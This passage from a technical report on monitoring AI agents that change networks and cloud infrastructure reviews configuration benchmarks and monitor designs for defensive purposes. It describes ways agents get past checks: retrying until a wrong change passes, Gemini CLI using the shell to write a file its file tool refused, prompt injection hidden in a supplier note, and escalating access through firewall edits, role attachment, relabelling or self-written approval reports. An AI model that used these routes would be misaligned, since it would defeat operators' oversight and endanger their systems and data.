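Which rules the script deletes depends on what the logs contain when it runs. It might delete none on a quiet night, but on a working day it would probably delete the rule for the web servers as well.

In most published tests, models write device commands or files that describe the desired result. The tests therefore provide plenty of evidence about invalid syntax, invented names and wrong results, but very little about scripts.

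### Syntax errors and invented details

Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, tested a GPT-4o agent on a network with two leaf switches, which machines plug into, and two spine switches. Every leaf connected to every spine, a common data-centre layout called a three-stage Clos network. They asked network operators to describe common management tasks in their own words, and ran 13 of the resulting requests three times each. The agent looked up the state of the network and then wrote the change in a format defined in YANG, the language that describes the configuration tree on NETCONF devices.

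Only 13 of the 39 outputs (33.33%) had proper YANG syntax at first. A syntax checker sent its error messages back to the agent, which corrected 87.5% of these errors within five rounds. About three outputs must have stayed invalid, though the exact number is unclear because 87.5% of the 26 faulty outputs is not a whole number.

In the end, human experts judged 76.92% of the outputs correct, which matches 30 of the 39. About six outputs therefore had valid syntax but were still wrong. The remaining errors included inconsistent addresses, missing settings for some devices and access lists without their "deny" rules. An access list without those rules can still admit all the traffic it should, so nobody may notice that it also admits traffic it should block.

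Information about the network mattered as much as the syntax checker. When the agent could not look up the network's state, it invented details in every output and got none right. It got 46.15% right when given the relevant configuration files in raw form, and 76.92% when given plain-language descriptions of the same files. The agent's builders ran these tests themselves, on a very small network.

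GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer of these errors. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) gave the free versions of three chatbots one prompt and a diagram of six routers, split between two networks that had to exchange routes. GPT-5.3's configuration gave every router all the routes it needed.

Gemini 3 Flash set up the exchange in only one direction, so four of the six routers were missing four of their six remote routes. With Mistral Medium 3, every router was missing five of its six. Politis tried each chatbot only once, which is too few trials to estimate an error rate. But Gemini's mistake would have passed a syntax check, because its only fault was leaving out commands.

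Models also do worse on equipment they have little information about. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, a 2026 case study at a large demonstration network, found that a chatbot often wrote incorrect configurations for devices whose documentation is not public.

### Commands that a device accepts

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether accepted commands work. The researchers wrote 96 task templates, based on vendor manuals, tutorials and practice exercises, and filled in each with five sets of addresses and other details to make 480 tasks. Each task ran on an emulated network of several routers with real vendor software.

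The agent could read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait and submit its work, with a limit of 20 turns. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, for example whether traffic to a certain address took the required path. Four models tried every task with and without "thinking", an extended reasoning step before each reply, for a total of 3,840 runs. The table gives the results without thinking.

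| Model | Actions rejected | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.5% | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% | 65.6% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.7% | 91.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 96.1% | 85.2% |

How often an agent's commands are rejected is a poor guide to whether the network works afterwards. Qwen3-32B completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, although the routers or the test software rejected only 9% of its actions. The two DeepSeek models had actions rejected about equally often, but Flash failed more than twice as many tasks as Pro.

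A router can accept a command and still behave wrongly, as happened in one recorded run. The agent had to steer traffic among four routers by making certain routes look longer than they were. It set a rule to do this for one address range on a router's port, then another on the same port for a different range. The router accepted the new rule and silently dropped the old one. The agent discovered this only when it looked at the resulting routes, then moved the new rule to another router. The run eventually passed every test. The DeepSeek agents spent roughly 52–59% of their actions on checks of this kind, not counting reading configurations and submitting.

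Some failed runs were unfinished rather than wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the 20-turn limit in most of its failures. When it submitted its work as complete, it was wrong about 4% of the time, compared with about 71% for Qwen3-32B. An unfinished job can still damage a live network, because the agent applies commands as it goes and the ones already applied stay in place.

Other agents changed details that the task had specified. In one run, an agent was given addresses beginning with 192.168 but replaced them with its own, beginning with 10. The network it built was consistent but didn't match the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents may fall back on familiar patterns from their training data.

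Thinking raised the pass rates of the other three models but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 85.2% to 73.8%. In 7.9% of its runs with thinking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted without trying to configure anything. In some of these runs, it sent several actions in one turn, which the test software does not allow, and gave up after receiving the error instead of sending them one at a time.

The pass rates may also be too high. The tests detect an unwanted side effect only if the task explicitly prohibits it, so an agent could open an unintended path between two networks and still receive a full score. The networks were also small, and the tasks did not cover rollback or equipment from several vendors.

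Results on larger networks are much worse. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty networks, each with 20 to 754 devices and two to eight faults. The models received the configurations and a list of symptoms and had to propose a repair, which Batfish simulated. The best model fully repaired only 25% of the networks, and repairs often broke something that had worked before.

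Part of the gap between 25% and 85% probably arises because agents in NetConfArena could try a command and look at the result. Network size also affects scores. In an older test, *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), agents averaged 13–38% on large, realistic network tasks and sometimes scored as low as 3%. An error rate measured on a handful of routers is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in a data centre.

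### Terraform

Requests for machines and storage go wrong in similar ways. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, asked models to write Terraform files for 186 tasks on AWS and put each file through three checks:

1. `terraform validate` checks the syntax and whether each setting exists for that kind of resource.
2. `terraform plan` fails if something the file refers to is missing.
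3. A policy program checks whether the planned resources match what the task asked for.

The table shows where each file first failed. In the last column, GPT-4o could look up documentation and had up to three more attempts after seeing its errors.

| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o with documentation and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails validation | 76 | 28 | 8 |
| Fails planning | 15 | 14 | 7 |
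| Fails the policy | 18 | 28 | 14 |
| Passes everything | 77 (41.4%) | 116 (62.4%) | 157 (84.4%) |

The newer model, GPT-5.4, failed fewer tasks overall than GPT-4o but more at the policy stage. Jouini calls this "failure promotion", because files that would once have failed validation now get far enough to fail a later check. Policy failures made up 17% of GPT-4o's failures, 40% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of the failures that remained after documentation and retries. As agents improve, syntax checkers catch a smaller share of the faults, and it becomes more important to have a written policy to compare the result with.

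The policy figures partly reflect flaws in the test. When GPT-4o could read the policies, 11 of its last 14 policy failures disappeared. Those 11 involved policies that required particular resource names the tasks never mentioned. Jouini attributes the other three to mistakes in the policies or in how the test applied them. The 14 failures are weak evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood the tasks, though an agent that doesn't know a company's naming rules could fail for the same reason.

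GPT-4o did worst on AWS permissions. Even with documentation and retries, it passed only 56% of the 25 tasks that dealt mainly with them, compared with 83–100% for the six other services that Jouini lists. The permissions tasks require embedding a policy written in one format in a Terraform file, which uses another.

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, collected 510 files from each model, using different prompts from Jouini's. Of GPT-5.4's files, 85.3% passed validation, close to the 84.9% in Jouini's test. Planning succeeded for 73.1% of those valid files, or 62.4% of the total. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer valid files, but planning succeeded for 71.2% of all its files.

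Of the 413 planning failures across the seven models, 346 came from incomplete files, in which the model had declared a variable but given it no value. Terraform stops and reports the missing variable, so this fault is easy to find and harmless. Showing the larger models an example file made the fault more common, because the example used variables and the models copied its structure.

A file that passes both checks can still create insecure resources. When the prompt did not mention security, none of 134 comparable results from Claude Opus 4 passed every rule of the security scanner Checkov. When the prompt listed the rules to follow, 31 passed. With Trivy, a less strict scanner, the number that passed rose from 4 to 124. The detailed list led GPT-5.4 to write more complicated files, and it did better on Trivy with general security advice.

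*Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, a 2026 paper on software made of several services, also describes earlier research in which feedback from real deployments helped models write files that deployed successfully. The files matched the user's intent and met security requirements much less often.

### Kubernetes manifests

Kubernetes seems to be easier for models. Its configuration files, called manifests, describe the objects that should run on a cluster. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tested repairs to 20 manifests with security faults. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models repaired all 20. Maverick, an open model, repaired 45% with a plain prompt, and all of them when a verifier reported the errors it found and the model tried again.

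*IaC-Guard-V* attributes the difference partly to structure, because manifests follow flat, well-documented formats while Terraform faults often involve several resources that depend on each other. The test used only twenty files, which is too few to show that errors are rare. It also involved repairing known faults, which is easier than deciding what a cluster needs.

A smaller model trained to generate Kubernetes manifests still made format errors. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, a 2026 paper by the model's developers, the best version passed 91.5% of the test examples. Some of the manifests that failed put the field for attaching disks in the wrong place, and others contained access rules without the required list of permitted operations.

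### How far repeated attempts help

Models corrected many errors in these tests after receiving feedback, but the number of attempts they needed varied. In Jouini's test, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used all four attempts on nearly all of the rest. An error message that rejects a setting does not give the right one, so a model that does not know it may guess again.

Qi, Yu and Huang (2025), in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*, found that success rates on 628 network configuration cases rose more slowly but kept rising for longer. Their system gives the model a working example from a similar network, runs each attempt in a disposable test network and returns a report on what failed. It passed 54.0% of the cases by the fifth attempt and 88.2% by the twentieth. Without the example and the structured prompt, it reached 53.8% by the twentieth. The developers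 ran these tests themselves, using models from 2024.

Most of these cycles took less than ten seconds, so twenty attempts are practical on a test network. On a live network, each failed attempt would affect other users. The final pass rate also counts a case that succeeded on its twentieth attempt the same as one that succeeded on its first.

### Which answers a fixed check can test

A reference answer is available in a benchmark but not when an agent is working on a real network. Masood and Nofal therefore looked for checks that need no reference answer, and built them into a system called Touchstone. Each check tests a condition that every correct answer must meet:

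answer is correct ⇒ answer passes the check

The reverse does not hold, so the usefulness of a check depends on how many wrong answers get through.

| Task | What the check requires | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictions in a list of requirements | An answer of "no conflict" only if no place is both allowed and forbidden to reach the same addresses | 0% |
| Translating a request into network rules | Only names and addresses from the request, and about the right number of rules | 5.6% |
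| Turning log lines into general templates | A template that can reproduce the original line | 14.4–30.0% |
| Answering questions about telecommunications | No check available | Not applicable |

The contradiction check can prove that two requirements conflict, such as when one lets staging reach the database and another forbids it. If it finds none, a conflict may still exist in wording that the check cannot parse. The check for log templates is weak because an overly general template can reproduce almost any line.

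Touchstone runs seven small models on the operator's own computers, so that most network data never leaves the company. It combines their answers by a weighted vote, applies the check and sends doubtful cases to GPT-5.5. The best small model was 84.0% accurate at finding contradictions, compared with 98.6% for the whole system. At translating requests, the figures were 74.0% and 93.8%. Touchstone sent GPT-5.5 16% of the cases when finding contradictions and 17% when translating requests.

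On the telecommunications questions, accuracy barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.2%, even though Touchstone again sent 16% of them to GPT-5.5. Masood and Nofal take this as evidence that the gains come from the checks rather than the voting or the larger model. However, GPT-5.5 itself answered only 84.2% of these questions correctly, so using it could improve accuracy less here, and the comparison is not entirely fair. They did not test Touchstone on the other tasks with the checks removed, which would have separated the effects more clearly.

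A strong check is also of little use if models rarely produce an answer that passes it. Touchstone tested programs for choosing network routes by running them, the most reliable check in the study. The small models wrote a passing program for only two of the eight tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved only four.

A program can check only part of the request to cut off staging. It can confirm that 10.0.3.0/24 is the staging subnet and that the new rule blocks it, but it can't determine whether anyone in staging needs the production data.

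## What can a monitor do with a request it cannot judge?

A computer that keeps a company's accounts can check that the sums add up, but not that the goods on an invoice arrived. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a security policy for such systems. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had served the military's need for secrecy at the expense of the commercial need for accurate data.

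Under Clark and Wilson's policy, staff can change the data only by running "well-formed transactions", which are programs that someone has certified to keep the data consistent. A payment program, for example, always takes from one account exactly what it adds to another. An audit trail records who ran which program. The policy also divides duties between people. Whoever certifies a program may not run it, and one employee might order goods, another record their arrival and a third pay for them. Paying a false invoice then requires several people to cooperate, even though no program can recognise that the invoice is false.

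A monitor for AI agents has the same limitation. In the example of the engineer who asks to cut staging off from the production database, the hardest of the five kinds of faulty request to judge is the script that deletes every firewall rule that recently admitted a connection to the database. On a working day, this script would delete rules 1 and 2 and take the website down. Refusing every script would prevent this but also block a lot of useful work.

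### Accepting only typed actions

A monitor can require typed actions from a fixed list. These actions resemble Clark and Wilson's transactions because an engineer writes and reviews each one before any agent can request it. Microsoft's playbooks apply the same idea to whole workflows.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a system of this kind that repairs slow services on Kubernetes. A planner, either a set of fixed rules or a language model, receives a summary of the slow requests, the load on each machine and any recent changes. It must reply with one of four actions.

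| Action | What it does | Limit per request |
|---|---|---|
| `scale_out` | Adds copies of a service | One copy |
| `resize_cpu` | Gives a service more processor time | A tenth of a processor core |
| `deschedule_one` | Evicts a copy so that it restarts, ideally on a quieter machine | One eviction |
| `rollback_canary` | Restores the earlier program after a faulty release | No extra capacity |

The planner has no permission to change the cluster. Separate software, which contains no language model, treats each reply as untrusted and processes it in four steps:

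1. Schema. The reply must parse and contain every required field, including the target, the expected effect and the condition for reversing the change.
2. Policy. The action must be on the allowed list, its target must not be on a list of protected services, and its numbers must be within the limits. If the planner reports low confidence, a person has to approve the action.
3. Feasibility. Just before acting, the software checks the quota, the disruption budget, any maintenance window and the number of repairs already under way.
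4. Execution. The software saves the old settings if it knows how to restore them, and changes only the named target.

The monitor applies one more check to language models. Users may notice a delay at the front of a website when the cause is a service further back. If the records of slow requests point to such a service, the monitor lets the model add capacity only there. Because the monitor has its own evidence of where the problem lies, it can catch an otherwise valid request from the model that has the wrong target.

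Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested the system on a four-machine cluster running a demonstration social network. They released a faulty version of one service, which wasted processor time in some runs and paused before replying in others. The rule-based planner restored the earlier version in all ten runs, in about 80 seconds on average. Kubernetes' own autoscaler, which responds to processor load, made five copies of the faulty program when the fault wasted processor time. It did nothing when the fault was a pause, and the service handled only 183 of the intended 400 requests a second.

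In another test, users noticed the problem in one service, but the fault was in another service behind it. The fixed rules and Anthropic's Sonnet model each chose the right service in all five runs, while the autoscaler never did. The benefit to users was less clear. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 2.4 seconds with the fixed rules, 3.1 with the autoscaler and 4.4 with Sonnet. Sonnet's figure may have been the highest because the repair had to wait for the model's reply.

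The gates allowed 77 of 78 recorded replies from language models and refused one that requested three extra copies. They also rejected all eleven deliberately bad inputs, which included an action called `delete_namespace`, a request for 99 copies and malformed JSON. The bad inputs that the paper describes have obvious faults in their form, so the test provides little evidence about valid but mistaken actions. In one invented case, the fixed rules prescribed more processor time for a service whose real problem was a busy program on the same machine. That action was useless but within every limit. The test software approved every plan that passed the gates, so the experiments do not show whether a person would have caught such a mistake.

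The main drawback of typed actions is that the list may not include the right repair. None of ARBITER's four actions edits a firewall. The AWS agent in Takayama's test couldn't restore a firewall rule for a similar reason. Engineers can add actions, but each one takes work to write and review. A very general action, such as "run this script", would bring back the original problem. A narrow action such as "remove the permit from this subnet to this database" would suit the staging request, although an agent could still fill in the wrong subnet.

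### Returning the error and letting the agent retry

A refusal is more useful if it includes a reason. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011; RFC 6241) defines error codes that network devices can use to give one. An agent that receives `access-denied` should stop, while one that receives `in-use` can try again later. The agent's choice of operation also affects whether it gets an error, since a device replies `data-missing` to a "delete" request for a rule that does not exist but silently ignores a "remove" request for the same rule.

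*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a stricter loop for placing computing jobs. A simulation tests each plan, and a plan that fails goes back to the planner with a new constraint that rules it out. Each failure adds a round trip. The planner is an optimisation program, which has to satisfy its constraints, but a language model receives the constraint as text and may repeat the mistake.

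Retrying is safe when the check covers everything that matters. Otherwise it gives the agent more chances to find a wrong request that passes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, wrong but acceptable to the check with probability q, and refused the rest of the time. If the attempts are independent and the agent continues until one passes:

share of accepted requests that are wrong = q / (p + q)

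Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 0.3 of making the correct change and q = 0.1 of making a wrong one. Unlimited retries raise the share of tasks done correctly from 30% to 75%, but they also raise the share that end in a wrong change from 10% to 25%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because each error message influences the next attempt. A message that explains the real fault raises p, but one that explains only how to satisfy the check may raise q.

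Suppose the only recorded invariant on the example network is that the web servers can reach the database. The agent first puts its rule denying 10.0.0.0/22 at the top of the firewall list, and the check rejects the change because the web servers would lose access. The agent then moves the rule to the bottom, where it has no effect. The check passes, but staging can still reach the database. To prevent this, the check must also test that staging can no longer reach the database, and somebody other than the agent should write that test before the agent's first attempt.

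An agent that is refused may also look for a way around the check. Gemini CLI, for example, used the shell to write a file that its file tool had refused to write. A monitor should therefore limit retries, then send the request and the failed attempts to a person.

### Asking a person

A human reviewer may know things that no record contains, such as whether the developers working in the staging environment need production data. But approval helps only if reviewers notice when something is wrong.

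*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests were harmful. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, so the last step looks harmless by itself.

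The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
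| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although it took longer to read and the volunteers found it more tiring. The consequence summary's advantage over the plain log is less certain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

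The study involved unpaid volunteers and imaginary office tasks, so engineers reviewing their own network might do better. But reviewers at work rarely face requests half of which are harmful, so they may pay less attention. A consequence summary also has to be correct. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that the monitor behind the summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so it would not have warned a reviewer about the rest.

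Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code changes written by agents had an approval rate 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. This doesn't prove that reviewers let more faults through, because some may have learned which changes they could trust.

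Reviewers may also lapse because they receive too many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second may be less safe than it looks, because routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. The paper relies on modelling rather than tests with people, but simple arithmetic supports the point. In the volunteer study, the median time for the full log was 38.6 seconds per request. At that rate, five requests take about three minutes and 500 take more than five hours.

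Many users respond by switching approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. A reviewer who receives only the text of the firewall script has the same problem.

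Some developers prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that these developers review approval requests less closely, and that only 20% of developers log or audit what their agents do. A developer who is watching is unlikely to interrupt a deletion in time if it takes only one request. The paper recommends letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether, which would reduce the number of prompts.

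Clark and Wilson's separation of duties suggests that more than one person should approve a change the monitor cannot judge. The engineer who asked for staging to lose access can confirm that the change matches the request, but a developer who works in staging is more likely to know whether it would break something, so the monitor should ask both.

### Trying the change in a copy

A dry run, such as `terraform plan`, works out what a request would do without carrying it out. A NETCONF client can mark an edit as "test-only", or load it into a candidate configuration, a separate draft that does not affect the running device. The NETCONF standard requires a device that offers validation to check at least for syntax errors. Further checks are optional, so a device could approve a rule that cuts off the web servers.

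For the firewall script, a monitor could make a disposable copy of the rules and logs and run the script there. This would produce a list of two changes, deleting rule 1 and deleting rule 2. Unlike the script, this list is a well-formed request, and a reachability check would show that the web servers would lose access to the database. If a list passes the check, the monitor should apply that list instead of running the script again, because the logs may have changed. The monitor also has to keep real credentials out of the copy, or the script could use them to change the real firewall.

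Predicting how services will behave is harder than listing which rules will change. GuardedAct, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, replaces each service with a simple stand-in that replays the last five minutes of measurements. It applies the proposed repair to these stand-ins and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. If a staging machine connects to the database briefly once an hour, a five-minute recording has a 1 in 12 chance of including the connection. The simulation would miss a disk that fills up over a day. The developers chose these durations as a compromise between accuracy and speed. A different kind of system would need stand-ins calibrated to it.

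Some effects are physical. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of moving computing jobs to a rack with inadequate cooling, which slows its machines. Planning software often leaves out how quickly temperature and power change, because including them would make the calculation too hard. The paper proposes testing each plan on a digital twin, a simulation continually updated with data from the real equipment. But *AI Sandboxes* (2026) warns that a twin can appear current even when it does not reflect changes in the network's layout, the calibration of its sensors or the authority to control equipment.

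Operators can measure how closely a copy of a network, called a digital twin, matches the original. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends choosing what to measure, such as delay or packet loss, and how large an error is acceptable. The operator then runs the same test on the real network and the twin simultaneously and compares the results. The operator must also decide beforehand what counts as a failed run to be excluded, so that nobody can drop inconvenient results later. A twin that passes is reliable for the quantities tested, but it may still omit some uses of the real system, such as an accountant downloading a report from staging every quarter.

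### Holding the effect and deciding later

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue in *KAIROS* that a monitor that can only release or refuse a request must either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Suppose a coding agent follows an online guide and writes a hook, here a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. This step appears in both legitimate guides and attacks. If the agent has done the same things up to that point in both cases, the monitor has the same evidence and must give the same answer.

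The Kairos system can also hold the request until there is more evidence. In this example, it keeps the hook in a copy of the files that only the agent can use. The agent continues working, and the hook runs when the agent saves a version of the code. If the hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, Kairos blocks the transfer and discards the hook before anything reaches the real files or the outside world.

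Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and controls its access to the project's files and the network. An operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive it. Kairos applies it as follows:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, refuse it.
2. If the values that control the effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from trusted sources, and its data may go to that destination, release it.
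3. Otherwise, leave the decision to a second language model or a person, who can consider what the agent did before and after making the request.

The second model cannot override a rule that forbids something, and if it fails to answer, Kairos blocks the effect. Kairos can wait for more evidence for some kinds of effect but not others.

| Effect | What Kairos does before the decision |
|---|---|
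| Writing or deleting a file | Makes the change in the agent's copy only |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Sending a request whose answer the agent needs | Makes the agent wait, because the decision must come first |

If Kairos refuses a held effect, it discards everything that depended on it and notifies the agent. The notice is necessary because Kairos cannot erase the agent's memory, which may still contain a false report of success.

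Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, the set of office tasks that Progent's developers also used. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A strict version, which refused everything the policy did not clear, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

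The strict version neither held requests nor used the second model, so the comparison does not show how much holding requests contributed. A second model that decided every case immediately might have recovered much of the lost work. The benchmarks also used simulated tools, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. In a separate benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, an attacker rewrote the instructions over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases with Kairos and 52.4% without it. The attacks that succeeded against Kairos targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

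Holding also reduces task completion more as a task goes on. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, agents completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps often needed the real result.

Infrastructure work would often have this problem. If Kairos held a request to delete rule 2, the agent would receive a stand-in reply. The agent would then probably read the firewall to check its work and find rule 2 still there, unless Kairos had already settled the request. Holding the deletion also produces little new evidence, because the change can't affect web traffic until it is applied. A hook's malicious behavior, by contrast, can show up inside the agent's copy.

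### Applying the change provisionally

Some harm becomes visible only when a change is live, so a monitor may have to apply the change and be ready to reverse it. Many network devices can do this through what Enns calls a confirmed commit. With the precautions that the standard recommends, it works like this:

1. The client locks the configuration so that nobody else can change it, and saves a copy.
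2. It loads the change into the candidate configuration, and the device validates it.
3. It commits the change provisionally. The device starts using the new configuration and starts a timer, which lasts ten minutes by default.
4. The client tests the network, for example by checking which machines it can still reach.
5. If the tests pass, the client confirms the change and releases the lock. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device restores the old configuration.

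The device normally also reverts the change if it restarts or the client's session ends. Because it needs no further message to do this, it can recover from a rule that cuts off the person or program that made it.

A provisional change offers less protection against an agent that has misunderstood its task, since that agent may confirm its own mistake. Separation of duties helps here too. A client can attach a token to a provisional change, and any session with that token can confirm it. A gateway could make the change on the agent's behalf and give the token only to a separate testing program. NETCONF's access rules can't enforce this by themselves, because they allow or deny the commit operation as a whole, whether provisional or permanent.

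Without a lock, reverting a change on a shared device can undo other people's work. Suppose an agent makes a provisional change at 10:00 and an engineer adds a rule for a new web server at 10:05. If the device reverts at 10:10, it may remove the engineer's rule too. A lock prevents this but makes everyone else wait up to ten minutes. If clients share the candidate configuration, one client's commit can also include another's unfinished edits. *NETCONF Private Candidates* (Cumming and Wills, 2024), a draft standard, proposes giving each client its own candidate so that it commits only its own changes.

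Automatic reversal also depends on a good test. ARBITER can restore the old settings after adding a copy of a service or changing its processor time, but only if copies of the service stop being ready for work. A service that is ready but slow would not trigger the reversal. ARBITER has no automatic reversal for its other two actions.

Deletions are harder to reverse because a configuration describes a disk but doesn't contain its data. If an agent deletes the database disk, restoring the configuration could at best produce an empty one. Sent messages are even harder to reverse. If an agent sends a password to an outside address, the company can change the password but can't take back the rest of the message. Even restoring a firewall rule doesn't recover the orders that customers abandoned while the website was down.

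A provider can keep deleted data for a while so that the deletion can be undone, as Railway now does for 48 hours. This uses storage and delays the removal of data that somebody does want erased.

### The firewall script under each response

Suppose the agent submits its script on a working day, when running it would delete rules 1 and 2.

| Response | What happens | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
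| Accept only typed actions | The monitor refuses the script | The agent chooses an allowed action but names the web subnet |
| Return the error | The agent rewrites the script as a list of rules to delete | The list includes rule 1, and no invariant protects the web servers |
| Ask a person | A reviewer decides | The reviewer sees only the script's text and approves it |
| Try it in a copy | The monitor learns that the script would delete rules 1 and 2 | The logs change and the monitor runs the script again instead of applying the list |
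| Hold the effect | The deletions wait while the agent continues | The wait reveals nothing about the website |
| Apply it provisionally | The website goes down until a test fails or the timer runs out | Nobody tests the website, and the agent confirms the change |

Running the script in a copy is the best first step, because it turns a request that nobody can judge into a list of two deletions. A reachability check can then show that both staging and the web servers would lose access to the database, and the agent can correct the request to delete only rule 2. A developer still has to say whether staging needs the connection. If the developer isn't sure, the monitor can apply the deletion provisionally, but a brief connection that staging makes once an hour would have only a 1 in 6 chance of falling within the default ten minutes. The timer would have to run for at least an hour to include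 that connection, and for three months to protect the accountant's quarterly report.

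## What if the requested change alters the access rules themselves?

Running a script in a copy of the system produces a list of changes, and a reachability check shows which connections those changes would cut. Some changes instead open access that nobody had before.

Suppose the repair agent on the example network may edit firewall rules but has no permission to read the database. It runs on a staging machine, 10.0.3.50, and an engineer has cut staging off from the database. The agent adds a rule at the top of the firewall list that permits 10.0.3.50 to reach the database on port 5432. If a settings file on that machine contains a database password, the agent can now read every customer record. It has only edited a firewall, as its permissions allow, and the cloud account's access rules still don't let it read the database.

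Attaching a role to a machine can have the same effect, because programs on the machine can then use the role's permissions. Suppose a backup program runs under a role that is allowed to read the database disk. An agent that manages the staging machines and is allowed to attach roles can attach the backup role to one of them, then run a command there to copy the disk.

Approvals can combine in this way too. Suppose one agent is allowed to approve disk deletions but not carry them out, and another is allowed to carry out only approved ones. If the deleting agent also writes the report that the approving agent reads before deciding, the deleting agent can largely approve its own requests.

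An operation's name does not reliably show whether it changes access. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. An agent denied only Permissions management could still expand its own access by editing labels. For example, if a rule allows it to delete any disk labelled "unused", it can put that label on any disk and then delete it.

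### The 1976 theorem

Before granting a permission, an administrator would like to know whether it could eventually lead to unintended access. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of access rules.

One model of access control represents a system as a table called an access matrix. The table has a row for each subject (a user, program or anything else that can act) and a column for each object. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, performs simple operations such as adding or deleting a right or creating a new subject.

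The backup role gives a small example. The table omits a column that stays empty.

| | Staging machine | Backup role | Database disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | manage | attach | |
| Staging machine | | | |
| Backup role | | | read |

Two commands are available:

- Attach. If the agent has "manage" over a machine and "attach" over a role, enter "act as" in the machine's cell for that role.
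- Borrow. If the agent has "manage" over a machine, the machine has "act as" over a role, and the role has "read" over a disk, enter "read" in the agent's cell for that disk.

Running Attach and then Borrow puts "read" in the agent's initially empty cell for the database disk. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. A matrix is unsafe for a right if any sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it. An administrator who may grant "read" could always do so, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

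A right counts as leaked even if the system deletes it immediately. For example, an agent might add a firewall permit, copy the data and remove the permit. Comparing the rules before and after the whole task would reveal no change.

The proof builds a computer out of access rules. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of moves. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues translate any such machine into an access matrix:

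1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes a further right, which only the subject under the head has over itself.
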